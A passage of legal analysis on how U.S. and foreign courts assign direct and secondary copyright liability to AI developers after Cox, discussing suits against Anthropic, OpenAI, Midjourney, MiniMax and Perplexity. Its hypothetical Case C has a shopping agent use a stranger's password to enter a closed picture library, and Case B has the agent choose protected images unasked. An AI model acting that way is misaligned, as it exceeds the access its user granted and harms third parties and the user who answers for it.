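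Amarin also complained about things Hikma had left out. An earlier Vascepa label had disclosed that nobody had determined the drug's effect on heart disease in patients with very high triglycerides, but Hikma's label did not. The press releases did not mention that regulators had approved the generic for only one of the two uses. Jackson replied that "mere omissions, inactions, or nonfeasance" cannot amount to active inducement. The statute covers someone who "actively induces" infringement, and linking an omission to a doctor's encouragement requires a series of guesses about what the doctor will infer from it. If omissions counted, she added, ordinary merchants could be liable for any misuse of their goods, however remote their connection with the wrongdoer.

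This can be reconciled with *Grokster*, where the missing filters counted against the defendants, if an omission can help prove a supplier's purpose but cannot be the act of encouragement. Grokster and StreamCast had sought out Napster's users, and their lack of filters helped explain why. There was no comparable act in Amarin's case. A developer's failure to restrict a model may not count as an omission in this sense, because the developer also designs and runs the model.

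In *Hikma*, the Court ended Amarin's claim on the complaint alone, before Amarin could demand Hikma's internal documents. The *Grokster* plaintiffs had obtained some of their most damaging evidence through such demands. A plaintiff who suspects a similar plan must now find enough evidence of encouragement before it can demand internal documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) expects the decision to make inducement claims harder to plead for other technologies too, and Bloomberg Government's *High Court’s ‘Skinny Label’ Ruling Boosts Patent Case Defenses* (2026) says it may give technology companies a new defense.

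### Aiding and abetting

Outside intellectual property, there is no staple-article rule. A company accused of assisting a fraud or a shooting cannot end the case by showing that its product has substantial lawful uses. The closest equivalent is in the law of aiding and abetting, which requires that the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong. Two recent decisions show how much this requirement protects ordinary suppliers.

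In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided and abetted a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, which a gunman carried out for the terrorist group ISIS. The plaintiffs sued under a federal statute that, as the law firm Rieders Travis quotes it, covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the platforms had knowingly hosted ISIS propaganda, promoted it through their algorithms and done too little to remove it. They lost because they did not allege that ISIS had received special treatment, and because the platforms' conduct was too remotely connected to the attack.

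In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached drug cartels, alleging that the manufacturers had aided unlawful sales by rogue dealers. The Court had little doubt that some such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify any specific criminal sale or plausibly allege that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, and they did not treat unlawful buyers differently from lawful ones.

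Justice Sotomayor discussed both cases in her separate opinion in *Cox*, which Justice Jackson joined. She would have applied aiding and abetting to copyright but still ruled for Cox. In her view, knowledge can support an inference of intent when the defendant is certain, or nearly certain, that its act will help bring about a particular wrong. The notices identified the connection used but not the person using it. The infringer could have been anyone in the household, or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own.

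Her reasoning therefore relies much more than the majority's on what Cox did not know. A service that can link each request to an identified customer would lose that protection under her approach, but the majority would still not hold it liable unless it encouraged the infringement or was tailored to it.

### Was the majority right?

Sotomayor objected that the majority had ruled out forms of liability that *Grokster* deliberately preserved. Souter had written in *Grokster* that *Sony* was never meant to exclude "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law", and aiding and abetting is one of those rules. Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because another company cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risking liability. She also predicted that providers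 would stop using the 1998 shield because they no longer needed it.

Ochoa agrees with her and finds almost no analysis in the majority opinion, which does not discuss the decades of appeals-court decisions it displaces. He adds that the two-part test rests on weak authority. Thomas drew it from Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster*, but she wrote for only three justices, never used the word "tailored" and did not suggest that her two categories were the only ones.

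Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept part of this criticism. They say that the majority misdescribed precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent", but they support the decision on balance because it replaces a confused body of law with a workable standard. They concede that a customer who announced plans to pirate would still get his connection, but note that he could also buy electricity, a telephone line and a network cable. They think a rule that held some of these suppliers liable and not others would be impossible to administer. They also deny that the ruling defeats the purpose of the 1998 statute, which they read as giving providers breathing room while courts worked out the rules on liability.

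Sotomayor has the stronger case on precedent, and Thomas did not answer her point about *Grokster* directly. He can only reply, more generally, that Congress should create any new forms of secondary liability. The practical objection is less convincing than Cotropia and Gibson suggest, since courts already distinguish between general and specific knowledge when they apply aiding and abetting to other wrongs. But the majority's rule is easier to predict, as Ochoa concedes, and he also thinks losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress could reverse the result by defining material contribution, or the necessary level of knowledge, in the Copyright Act.

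A supplier's liability currently depends on the kind of wrong. Suppose a company keeps supplying a customer that it knows is breaking the law. The company has not encouraged the customer, and its product has substantial lawful uses.

| The customer's wrong | Is the supplier liable for assisting? |
|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | No, under *Cox* |
| Patent infringement | No, because there is no active step and the product is a staple article |
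| Trademark infringement | Yes, under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), unless courts revise that rule after *Cox* |
| Most other wrongs | Possibly, if the supplier is nearly certain that it is helping with a specific wrong |

The trademark rule is an exception. Under *Inwood*, a manufacturer is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa observes that "reason to know" sounds more like negligence than intent, and he expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge the rule. He also expects copyright owners to turn to vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change.

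### Where the product's own abilities fit in

Inducement, the tailored-service test and aiding and abetting all depend on the supplier's purpose, not on how capable the product is or how much it decides for itself. The tailored-service test comes closest to depending on capability because what people can do with the product matters, but only as evidence of the supplier's purpose.

In *Taamneh*, the platforms' algorithms made choices of their own, at least in a limited sense, because they selected posts to recommend without an employee approving each one. The plaintiffs treated those recommendations as assistance to ISIS, but the Court focused on whether the companies had singled ISIS out for help. In *Grokster*, the defendants' software kept running without them, but that independence did not help their case.

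Suppose one developer offers the lamp seller a simple image-search tool, and another offers an agent that finds pictures, downloads them and puts them on her site. If neither encourages infringement, both have the same defense to a claim of contributory infringement, even though the agent does nearly all the work. If both advertise that customers will never have to pay a photographer again, the photographer could use the ads against either developer as evidence that it meant to encourage infringement. A developer's decision to leave out an approval step might be further evidence of its purpose but, like the missing filters in *Grokster*, would be weak evidence without an act of encouragement.

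These rules also require someone else to have committed a wrong. In Case A, where the shop owner tells the agent to copy a particular photograph, she has plainly committed one. In Case B, where the agent chooses protected pictures, she may have infringed copyright without meaning to. In Case C, where the agent used a stranger's password, a claim that the developer aided a crime would fail if the offense requires a guilty state of mind and no person had one, because nobody would have committed the crime.

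## How have these rules been applied to AI companies?

Copyright owners began suing AI developers while courts still held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. In 2024 and 2025, courts allowed several claims over what users did with AI models to proceed. After *Cox*, many of the plaintiffs who had relied on that test dropped those claims. The strongest claim now is against a company that advertised its video generator with other people's characters. The rulings so far decide only whether a complaint would state a valid claim if its allegations were true, and no jury has decided any of these claims.

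### Finding a user who infringed

A secondary liability claim requires that someone else infringed directly. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors tried to meet that requirement by arguing that every output of Meta's Llama models was an unlawful adaptation of the books used in training. Meta would then have been vicariously liable for all of those outputs. Anderson recounts that the court rejected the theory. Without it, a plaintiff has to show that some user obtained a copy of a particular work.

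Music publishers led by Concord had trouble showing third-party infringement when they sued Anthropic, whose Claude models allegedly reproduced song lyrics on request. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their contributory and vicarious claims but let them try again. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, the complaint alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts in their examples. Judge Lee did not decide whether responses to those prompts could count as a third party's infringement. One objection to counting them is that a publisher who sends an investigator to request its own lyrics has consented to the copy.

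The publishers did not have Anthropic's records of what real users asked for, so they described Anthropic's own safeguards instead. Their amended complaint alleged that Anthropic's guardrails detected requests for lyrics and notified the company each time, and that the company had studied cases in which the guardrails failed. In her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Lee held that these allegations, if true, showed actual knowledge of specific infringements by users. Anthropic denied the allegations, but whether they were true was a question for a later stage of the case.

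Under the ruling, Anthropic's efforts to prevent infringement became the evidence that it knew about infringement, so a developer that never looked for any would have been harder to sue. *Cox* largely removes that problem from contributory claims, because knowledge alone is no longer enough for liability.

A claim that the developer itself infringed can also fail for lack of examples. The publishers' second suit against Anthropic covers roughly 21,000 works. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the publishers had not identified a single infringing output in their complaint. In November 2026 a judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

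### A sold product and a continuing service

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging among other things that they had contributed to infringement by people who used GPT-based products to reproduce its articles. The defendants relied on the Betamax decision and argued that a product's characteristics cannot by themselves prove guilty intent. They also said that knowing that infringement was possible is different from knowing about specific infringements.

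Judge Sidney Stein let the claim proceed in April 2025. According to Anderson, Stein held that neither *Sony* nor *Grokster* ruled out liability for material contribution, and he stressed the "ongoing relationship" between the direct and the contributory infringer at the time of the infringement. To satisfy the knowledge requirement at that stage, it was enough that the defendants plausibly knew or should have known what users were doing.

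Anderson, writing before *Cox*, generalizes that distinction, arguing that the staple-article rule covers only a product's design and sale, which were all the studios could attack in Sony's case. The rule therefore does not cover a claim against a hosted AI service that is based on other facts, such as the provider's power to close accounts, its treatment of repeat infringers and the money it keeps collecting from them.

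On this view, a developer's exposure to liability depends on how much control it keeps over the use of its model. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or others. Anderson places the academic language model BLOOM near the low end of developer control, although even its makers reserve the right to restrict its use.

The argument is sound for vicarious liability, which depends on control and profit. For contributory infringement, the argument needed the material-contribution theory that Judge Stein accepted. The U.S. Supreme Court has since rejected that theory in a case where the provider also had a continuing relationship with its customers. A plaintiff could still argue that a company that writes the answer is closer to the infringement than one that transmits data. But that would be a stronger reason to hold the company directly liable than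 to find that it intended to help someone else infringe.

The artists who sued Stability AI alleged that the company induced infringement by distributing its image model, Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 the court in *Andersen v. Stability AI* allowed the claim to proceed, finding it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement. That reasoning now looks vulnerable because, under *Cox*, a product's design shows the necessary intent only if the product has no substantial lawful uses, and people can use an image generator to make many original pictures. The artists would need evidence that Stability encouraged users to copy.

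### The retreat after Cox

OpenAI responded to *Cox* by asking for judgment on the contributory claims. The Times and the Daily News dropped the claims based on material contribution and agreed to their dismissal with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. The resulting August 2026 orders cover claims against both OpenAI and Microsoft "premised on alleged direct infringement by end users," as quoted in *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits.

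The newspapers had also asked to add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. Judge Stein refused because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints so late. He therefore did not have to decide whether a hosted AI service differs from an internet connection. He permanently dismissed the active claim of another publisher, Ziff Davis. But he dismissed without prejudice the part he had put on hold, which concerned models from o1 to GPT-5, so Ziff Davis can file that part again.

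News publishers suing the developer Cohere also retreated, dropping their contributory claims in July 2026. A judge had let their inducement claim proceed in November 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) explains that she credited allegations that Cohere promoted its system's ability to search the web for the latest news. This was weak evidence of encouragement, because a company can promote access to news without promoting the copying of articles. If courts apply *Hikma*'s reasoning on patents to copyright, an advertisement that a customer might take as an invitation to infringe will not be enough to prove inducement.

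The music publishers gave up more than *Cox* required. Judge Lee's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) records that in April they sought to dismiss both their contributory and their vicarious claims with prejudice. She noted that their second suit contained a nearly identical vicarious claim and told the parties to discuss dropping it too. The publishers then dropped that claim, but without prejudice, according to Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*.

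Wieduwilt attributes both withdrawals to *Cox*. That explanation is convincing for the contributory claim but less so for the vicarious one, which the U.S. Supreme Court had not considered. The first suit had also reached summary judgment, where the publishers needed evidence, not just allegations, that real users had infringed. Whatever the reason for the withdrawals, no court has cleared Anthropic of vicarious liability. One contributory claim remains in the second suit. It alleges that two of Anthropic's founders directed employees to download pirated works, so it does not depend on what Claude's users did.

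### Advertising and purpose-built tools

MiniMax, a Chinese company, marketed its image and video generator Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. allege that the company advertised it on social media with generated pictures of their characters and paid Instagram users to do the same (Loeb & Loeb, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, 2026). The company also allegedly sponsored tutorials. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one that showed people how to make a video of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park.

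On May 22, 2026, two months after *Cox*, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the studios' case against MiniMax. He held that the advertising, if proven, was an affirmative step to induce infringement. MiniMax resembles the Kalem company, which lost in 1911 after advertising its films as a *Ben Hur* spectacle. The judge also accepted sample images generated by the studios' lawyers as plausible evidence that Hailuo AI readily produces infringing pictures when prompted. Advertising full of protected characters makes it more plausible that customers also generated such pictures.

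Midjourney, which runs a subscription image generator, is trying to distinguish itself from MiniMax. In July 2026 it asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claims brought by Disney, Warner Bros. and other studios. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argues that the studios do not allege that it affirmatively encouraged anyone to infringe. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' response that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Midjourney replied on August 25 that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties for whom it was not responsible.

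That reply is the latest known filing on the motion. The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage on September 29, when a magistrate judge approved a procedure for handing over Midjourney's training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Both sides agree that encouragement is necessary, so the ruling should depend much more on what the complaint says about Midjourney's own promotion than on how many infringing pictures its subscribers made.

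A plaintiff without such advertisements can try to show that the developer supplied something with no substantial lawful use. That argument is almost certain to fail against a general-purpose model, but *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided in May 2026, suggests that it can be made against part of a product. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that NVIDIA offered a toolkit for building language models, which plainly had lawful uses. The authors who sued challenged only some scripts in the toolkit, which downloaded and prepared a dataset that allegedly contained pirated books. The court found it plausible that those scripts had no lawful use.

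The same approach could apply to an AI agent that includes a tool for removing photographers' watermarks. But it needs a limit, because a plaintiff free to define the product as narrowly as it likes could find a suspicious part in almost any software. NVIDIA may also be able to show lawful uses for its scripts once there is evidence.

*Grecco v. Twitter* goes further and is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and said it ignored them. Six days after *Cox*, a judge in California let his claims proceed because the company Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz concludes that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringements. But willful blindness is only a substitute for knowledge, and seven justices had just held in *Cox* that a provider can know about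 infringement, continue its service and still not be liable. Plaintiffs will probably cite *Grecco* against an AI developer that ignores notices about particular outputs, though an appeals court might well reject its reasoning.

### Control and profit

Vicarious liability depends on supervision and direct profit, not intent. Courts developed the doctrine by comparing employers, who supervise the work and profit from it, with landlords, who collect a fixed rent and don't supervise their tenants.

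Napster was closer to an employer because it could block users from its central index, and the courts held it vicariously liable. Under the *Napster* test, a company with a right to police its system must use that right "to its fullest extent", but only as far as the system's existing architecture allows. Developers of file-sharing programs without a central index have escaped vicarious liability because they could not supervise their users.

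A developer that hosts its model will find it hard to deny that it can supervise, while one whose model runs on other people's computers has a much better defense. Some cases fall in between, because a contract may give a company rights that it cannot easily exercise. In Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025), the trial judge threw out a jury's verdict against Disney over a contractor's infringement because he saw too little evidence that Disney had the practical ability to supervise the contractor, but the appeals court reversed him.

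Direct profit is the harder element to prove, and it may depend on how a developer charges. The infringement must attract customers, although it need not be the main reason they come. In *Cox*, the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals found that charging a flat monthly fee did not amount to profiting directly from infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review only the contributory claim, so the ruling on direct profit stands, but it does not bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing most of the AI cases.

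When an AI service charges by use, the connection between its outputs and its revenue is fairly direct. The music publishers alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user requested their lyrics and again each time Claude's interface for business customers produced them. Judge Lee accepted this as a direct financial benefit and also found it plausible that the lyrics attracted customers.

An ordinary monthly subscription looks more like Cox's flat fee. The photographer would need evidence that people subscribed because they could get infringing pictures, or that they left when the developer stopped producing them. But the comparison with Cox is imperfect, because an internet provider sells a connection to music that comes from elsewhere, while an image generator sells the pictures themselves. Anderson's example is the wave of GPT-4o images in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao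 Miyazaki, which coincided with OpenAI's removal of some content restrictions. Copyright does not protect a style, but Anderson thinks users probably copied protected characters as well.

Anderson also doubts that a free version would protect a developer, because it markets the paid one. A free version may market the service as a whole, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the chance to infringe attracted paying customers. Academic developers that charge nothing are in a safer position.

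Keeping control over users exposes a developer to vicarious claims, but once it has that control, using it vigorously is the best defense.

### The shop owner's agent

In Case A, the shop owner tells the agent to copy a named photographer's picture. If the photographer had already warned the developer about her, he could have argued in 2025 that the developer knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it by continuing to serve her. Now he must show that the developer encouraged the infringement, or that some part of the agent has no lawful use. He could still bring a vicarious claim, but one photographer will struggle to prove that customers pay for the agent because it copies pictures like his.

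Case B is more complicated because the shop owner asked only for free pictures that would sell, and the agent chose protected ones. She may still be a direct infringer, since innocent intent is no defense. If she is, the developer can argue that it did not intend to help her infringe, because neither of them had infringement in mind. If she is not, the developer did not help her infringe. The studios' complaint against MiniMax touches on the same problem by alleging that Hailuo AI's outputs often included costumes, accessories and backgrounds "beyond what was specified in the prompt." The more protected material the system adds by itself, the less the infringement looks like something a user did with the company's help.

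In Case C, the agent uses a stranger's password to enter a closed picture library. Copying pictures there could raise a copyright claim, but the intrusion itself would not. Vicarious liability is hard to apply, although the developer can supervise the agent and earns money from its work. The agent is not a person for whose infringement the developer could answer, and the shop owner neither asked for the copying nor knew about it.

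AI companies have argued both sides of this problem. Stability argued in *Andersen* that the artists' inducement claim was really a direct infringement claim. The judge answered that this depends on how Stable Diffusion works and how people other than Stability use it, and he left the question for a later stage, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", contends in a suit brought by CNN that it cannot be liable for automated responses to users' prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. If a court accepted Perplexity's argument in Case B and also found that the shop owner had not made the copies, the photographer would have no infringer to sue.

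## When the system chooses the content, who has made it?

If an infringing picture counts as the developer's own copy rather than a user's, the rules on secondary liability do not apply. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that its product has lawful uses, and the photographer need not show that the developer encouraged anyone to infringe. What the company knew about the picture affects only the damages. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

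Direct claims have become more important since *Cox* because copyright owners can no longer win a contributory claim by proving knowledge. American courts decide direct claims by asking whose "volitional conduct" produced the copy, meaning whose act counts as making it. They developed this test for machines that copied whatever users told them to.

### The person who presses the button

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a critic of the Church of Scientology had posted the church's copyrighted texts to an online discussion group through a small bulletin-board service, which reached the internet through a provider called Netcom. Netcom's computers copied his posts automatically, as they copied everything that passed through them. A federal court in California compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it, and said that direct infringement requires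 "some element of volition or causation" (quoted in the blog Copyhype, 2026). The court feared that a stricter rule would make the entire internet liable, but noted that a provider might still be secondarily liable.

Other courts extended the test. In 2004 one protected a property-listings website whose staff had screened users' photographs before they appeared. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York applied the test to Cablevision, a cable company that supplied the content as well as the machinery. Cablevision let subscribers record programs on its servers instead of on a box at home. The court held that the subscriber made the copy, because the subscriber was "the person who actually presses the button". It distinguished a command to a machine, which carries it out automatically, from a request to a shop employee, who then decides to operate the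 copier.

Cablevision had chosen which channels to carry, but the court thought that choice too remote from the copying. It contrasted the recorder with Cablevision's video-on-demand service, where the company picked the individual programs.

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to addressing this question in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna to pick up a broadcast and streamed the program over the internet. The Court held, six to three, that Aereo itself performed the programs, because its service closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976. The majority did not mention volitional conduct, though it said that a user's part in selecting the content might matter in other cases.

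Justice Scalia's dissent, which Justice Thomas joined, is more useful for AI. Scalia wrote that a copy shop is not a direct infringer because its customers choose what to copy. A video-on-demand service such as Netflix also responds automatically to its customers, but it chooses the films, and he regarded that choice as the service's own act, directed at particular works. He thought Aereo was like a copy shop that gives its customers a library card.

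Lower courts have mostly kept the volitional-conduct test, and according to Copyhype, they seem to have followed the dissent more than the majority. The courts disagree about what the test means. Some ask who pressed the button, while others ask whose conduct was the close, effective cause of the copying, a question that can have more than one answer.

### Perplexity's defense

Perplexity's "answer engine" searches the web and has a language model write an answer from the text it finds. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued the company in December 2025 over answers that allegedly reproduced their articles. In its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), Perplexity relies on *Cartoon Network* to argue that the user presses the button and the engine runs automatically, with nobody at the company doing anything between the question and the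 answer. It had already made this argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025).

The examples in the newspapers' complaints help Perplexity. In several prompts, the user asked for the contents of a specific article, and in another, the user asked for the first five paragraphs. Perplexity suspects that the newspapers or their lawyers wrote these prompts. Someone who requests a named article looks much like a Cablevision subscriber who orders a recording of a named program.

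The comparison works less well for ordinary questions. One of Perplexity's examples is "How many Vermeer paintings currently exist in the world?" If the answer included a paragraph from the Times, the user would have asked only for a number, and Perplexity's system would have picked both the newspaper and the paragraph. The newspapers do allege that copied passages appear when users ask about something the newspapers have reported, without requesting the article.

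Perplexity accepts that a company can be directly liable if its system makes unlawful copies without a user's request. It cites *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), in which an online music service fetched album covers that its customers had not specifically requested. So the dispute is partly about what counts as a request. If any question counts as a request for whatever the engine puts in its answer, companies would almost never be directly liable on this basis for what their AI systems copy, because nearly everything those systems produce is a response to some instruction.

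Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, points out that copying may occur at several stages: when Perplexity collects an article, stores it in an index, loads it into memory to answer a question, and generates the text. Britannica (2025) also alleges in its complaint that Perplexity itself copies at more than one stage. Of the newspapers' two claims for direct copyright infringement, Perplexity's motion challenges only the one about answers, not the one about copying articles to feed its engine. Even a complete victory on the motion would therefore not rule out direct liability.

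Garhart expects the defense to fail at this early stage. He argues that volitional conduct has never required an intent to infringe, and that a company makes many deliberate choices when it builds a system that predictably reproduces journalism. But he wrote six days before *Cox* and assumed that the newspapers could fall back on a contributory claim based on knowledge. Perplexity now argues that its users make the copies and that it did nothing to induce them. If both arguments succeed, the newspapers will have to rely on a vicarious claim, which Perplexity also contests, or sue individual readers over the answers.

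The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity cannot blame users for the outputs of a system it built with copied news, as Law360 reports. Copying articles to build a system does not by itself prove who made a later copy, but Pager's *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?* argues that an AI company is directly liable for an infringing output if its system took in the original work. He reasons that assembling a library of works and making it available for copying is a volitional act, which is essentially Scalia's point about Netflix. This argument fits an engine with an index of articles fairly well, but it is harder to apply to a trained model, which may or may not retain a particular work.

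Earlier rulings on AI outputs do not settle the matter. Judge Stein let authors, including George R. R. Martin, pursue OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs because he thought a jury could find the outputs similar enough to their books, according to Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) reports that Stein again accepted in December 2025 that a claim could rest on outputs. Another New York judge let publishers sue Cohere directly over summaries of their articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). Perplexity says that nobody raised its argument about volitional conduct before Stein.

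### The picture and the character

The film studios accuse Midjourney of infringing copyright directly and of helping its subscribers infringe. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) summarizes Midjourney's answer that its tool creates pictures from scratch in response to prompts, and that the company cannot actively police tens of millions of users. Robert Rosenberg, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Law, rejected any comparison with a video site: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work."

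If Midjourney's system draws each picture afresh, the company can deny that it stores and retrieves film stills. But that answer may hurt its defense, because the company then looks less like the owner of a photocopier. A subscriber who types "Batman in the rain" leaves the system to decide how Batman stands and how the light falls on his cape.

However, the subscriber chose Batman, and the studio owns the character. A court could reasonably say that the subscriber selected the protected content and Midjourney's system filled in the rest. The direct claim would be stronger if a subscriber asked for "a masked hero on a rooftop" and got Batman anyway. Under Pager's approach, Midjourney could be liable for both pictures if its training data included Batman. The subscriber would probably be liable only for the picture whose prompt named Batman, since Pager bases a user's liability on the prompt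 and the intention behind it.

Warner Bros. also alleges that Midjourney displays infringing outputs on its own website to promote the service, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2025* (2025). This direct claim depends less on who made the pictures, because public display is a separate right under the Copyright Act. Midjourney would have trouble attributing the display to subscribers if its staff chose the pictures, but if the site posts subscribers' pictures automatically, the dispute about volitional conduct arises again.

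### Users who control too little

The US Copyright Office does not treat people who only wrote prompts for an AI-generated picture as its authors. It compares them to a client who gives an artist general instructions. National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) suggests that users who control the output too little to be its authors may also control it too little to be direct infringers. The article makes an exception for prompts that deliberately aim at a copyrighted work, and notes that no court has yet directly decided whether a user is liable.

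Authorship and infringement require different things, so a user could be responsible for the copying in a picture credited to the machine, odd as that seems. A student who photocopies a novel has made a copy, even though she contributes nothing original and so is not an author. Control over artistic details matters for authorship, but the user's choice of protected material is more relevant to infringement, and a user can make that choice with a three-word prompt.

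The argument is stronger in Case B, where the shop owner wanted free pictures and the agent found protected ones. She chose neither the photographer nor the photograph, but a court might still hold that she initiated the copying.

In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Michael Goodyear applies the same reasoning to developers. His example is a student who asks Claude for a love song and unknowingly receives lyrics close to Taylor Swift's. The student did not want Swift's words, and the developer had probably tried to prevent such copying. Goodyear concludes that neither of them intended it. He proposes that courts treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person and the direct infringer, and hold people secondarily liable if they were at fault. Under this approach, a developer that learned of a problem would have to revise the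 system to stop similar infringements.

Goodyear's 2024 proposal relies on the material-contribution rule, which *Cox* has since rejected. Without that rule, the infringer would be a legal person with no money, while a developer that ignored the problem might owe nothing. Congress could fix this by enacting his duty to revise, but it could impose such a duty without making software a legal person.

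### How courts elsewhere treat the user's part

German and Chinese courts have gone further than American ones in deciding who makes an AI output. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), a German music-rights society sued because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics almost word for word. The Munich court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs. The users had entered only simple prompts, and the models had supplied the words. OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for how the models worked. According to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, the court also found that the models had memorized the lyrics, and it compared the form in which they were stored to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller but less accurate.

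Clifford Chance criticizes the judgment for not clearly separating liability for training the model, using it and generating outputs. The judgment's emphasis on simple prompts also leaves open who would be liable if a user worked hard to extract a text. The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, though Suno can appeal. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) cites early reports that outputs may infringe in Germany if people can retrieve them there, but this does not settle who made them.

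In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the English High Court did not decide who copies when Stable Diffusion generates a picture, because Getty dropped its claim that certain outputs infringed its photographs before the trial ended. The court did consider the role of users in the trademark claim, which concerned generated pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Stability blamed users' prompts, but the judge rejected that argument because Stability controlled the training data that the watermarks came from.

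Two Chinese cases about the superhero Ultraman reached different results on direct liability. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as examples of a strict approach and a fault-based one.

In the Guangzhou case, a website produced pictures of Ultraman when users typed prompts about him. The court held the operator liable for copying and for making the pictures available online, without considering the users' role. It considered the operator's degree of fault only when setting damages.

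In the Hangzhou case, users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train small add-on models that could draw him. The court said that users' commands determined the content and found that the platform had neither uploaded the pictures nor published the results. The platform was therefore not directly liable, but it was liable for contributory infringement because it had failed to take reasonable care. The court considered how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how the platform made money and what precautions it had taken.

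These rulings are easier to reconcile than the labels "strict" and "fault-based" suggest. In Munich and Guangzhou, the operator's system produced the protected material in response to short requests, whereas in Hangzhou the users supplied it. Scalia's contrast between a copy shop and Netflix would lead to much the same results on direct liability. The big difference is that a platform that is not the direct infringer can be liable for carelessness under the Hangzhou ruling, but not under American law after *Cox*.

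### False statements and Section 230

Liability for false statements can also depend on who made the content. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that comes from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A newspaper is therefore generally immune from liability for a reader's comment on its website, but not for its own article.

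A chatbot's answer looks more like the article. If the system invents an accusation of theft, no other person has written it. At a hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect text that an AI system generates itself. A developer has a better argument for immunity if the system merely quotes an accusation from someone else's website. In other cases, the user's prompt is unlikely to restore immunity, because a company responsible for only part of the content is still a content provider.

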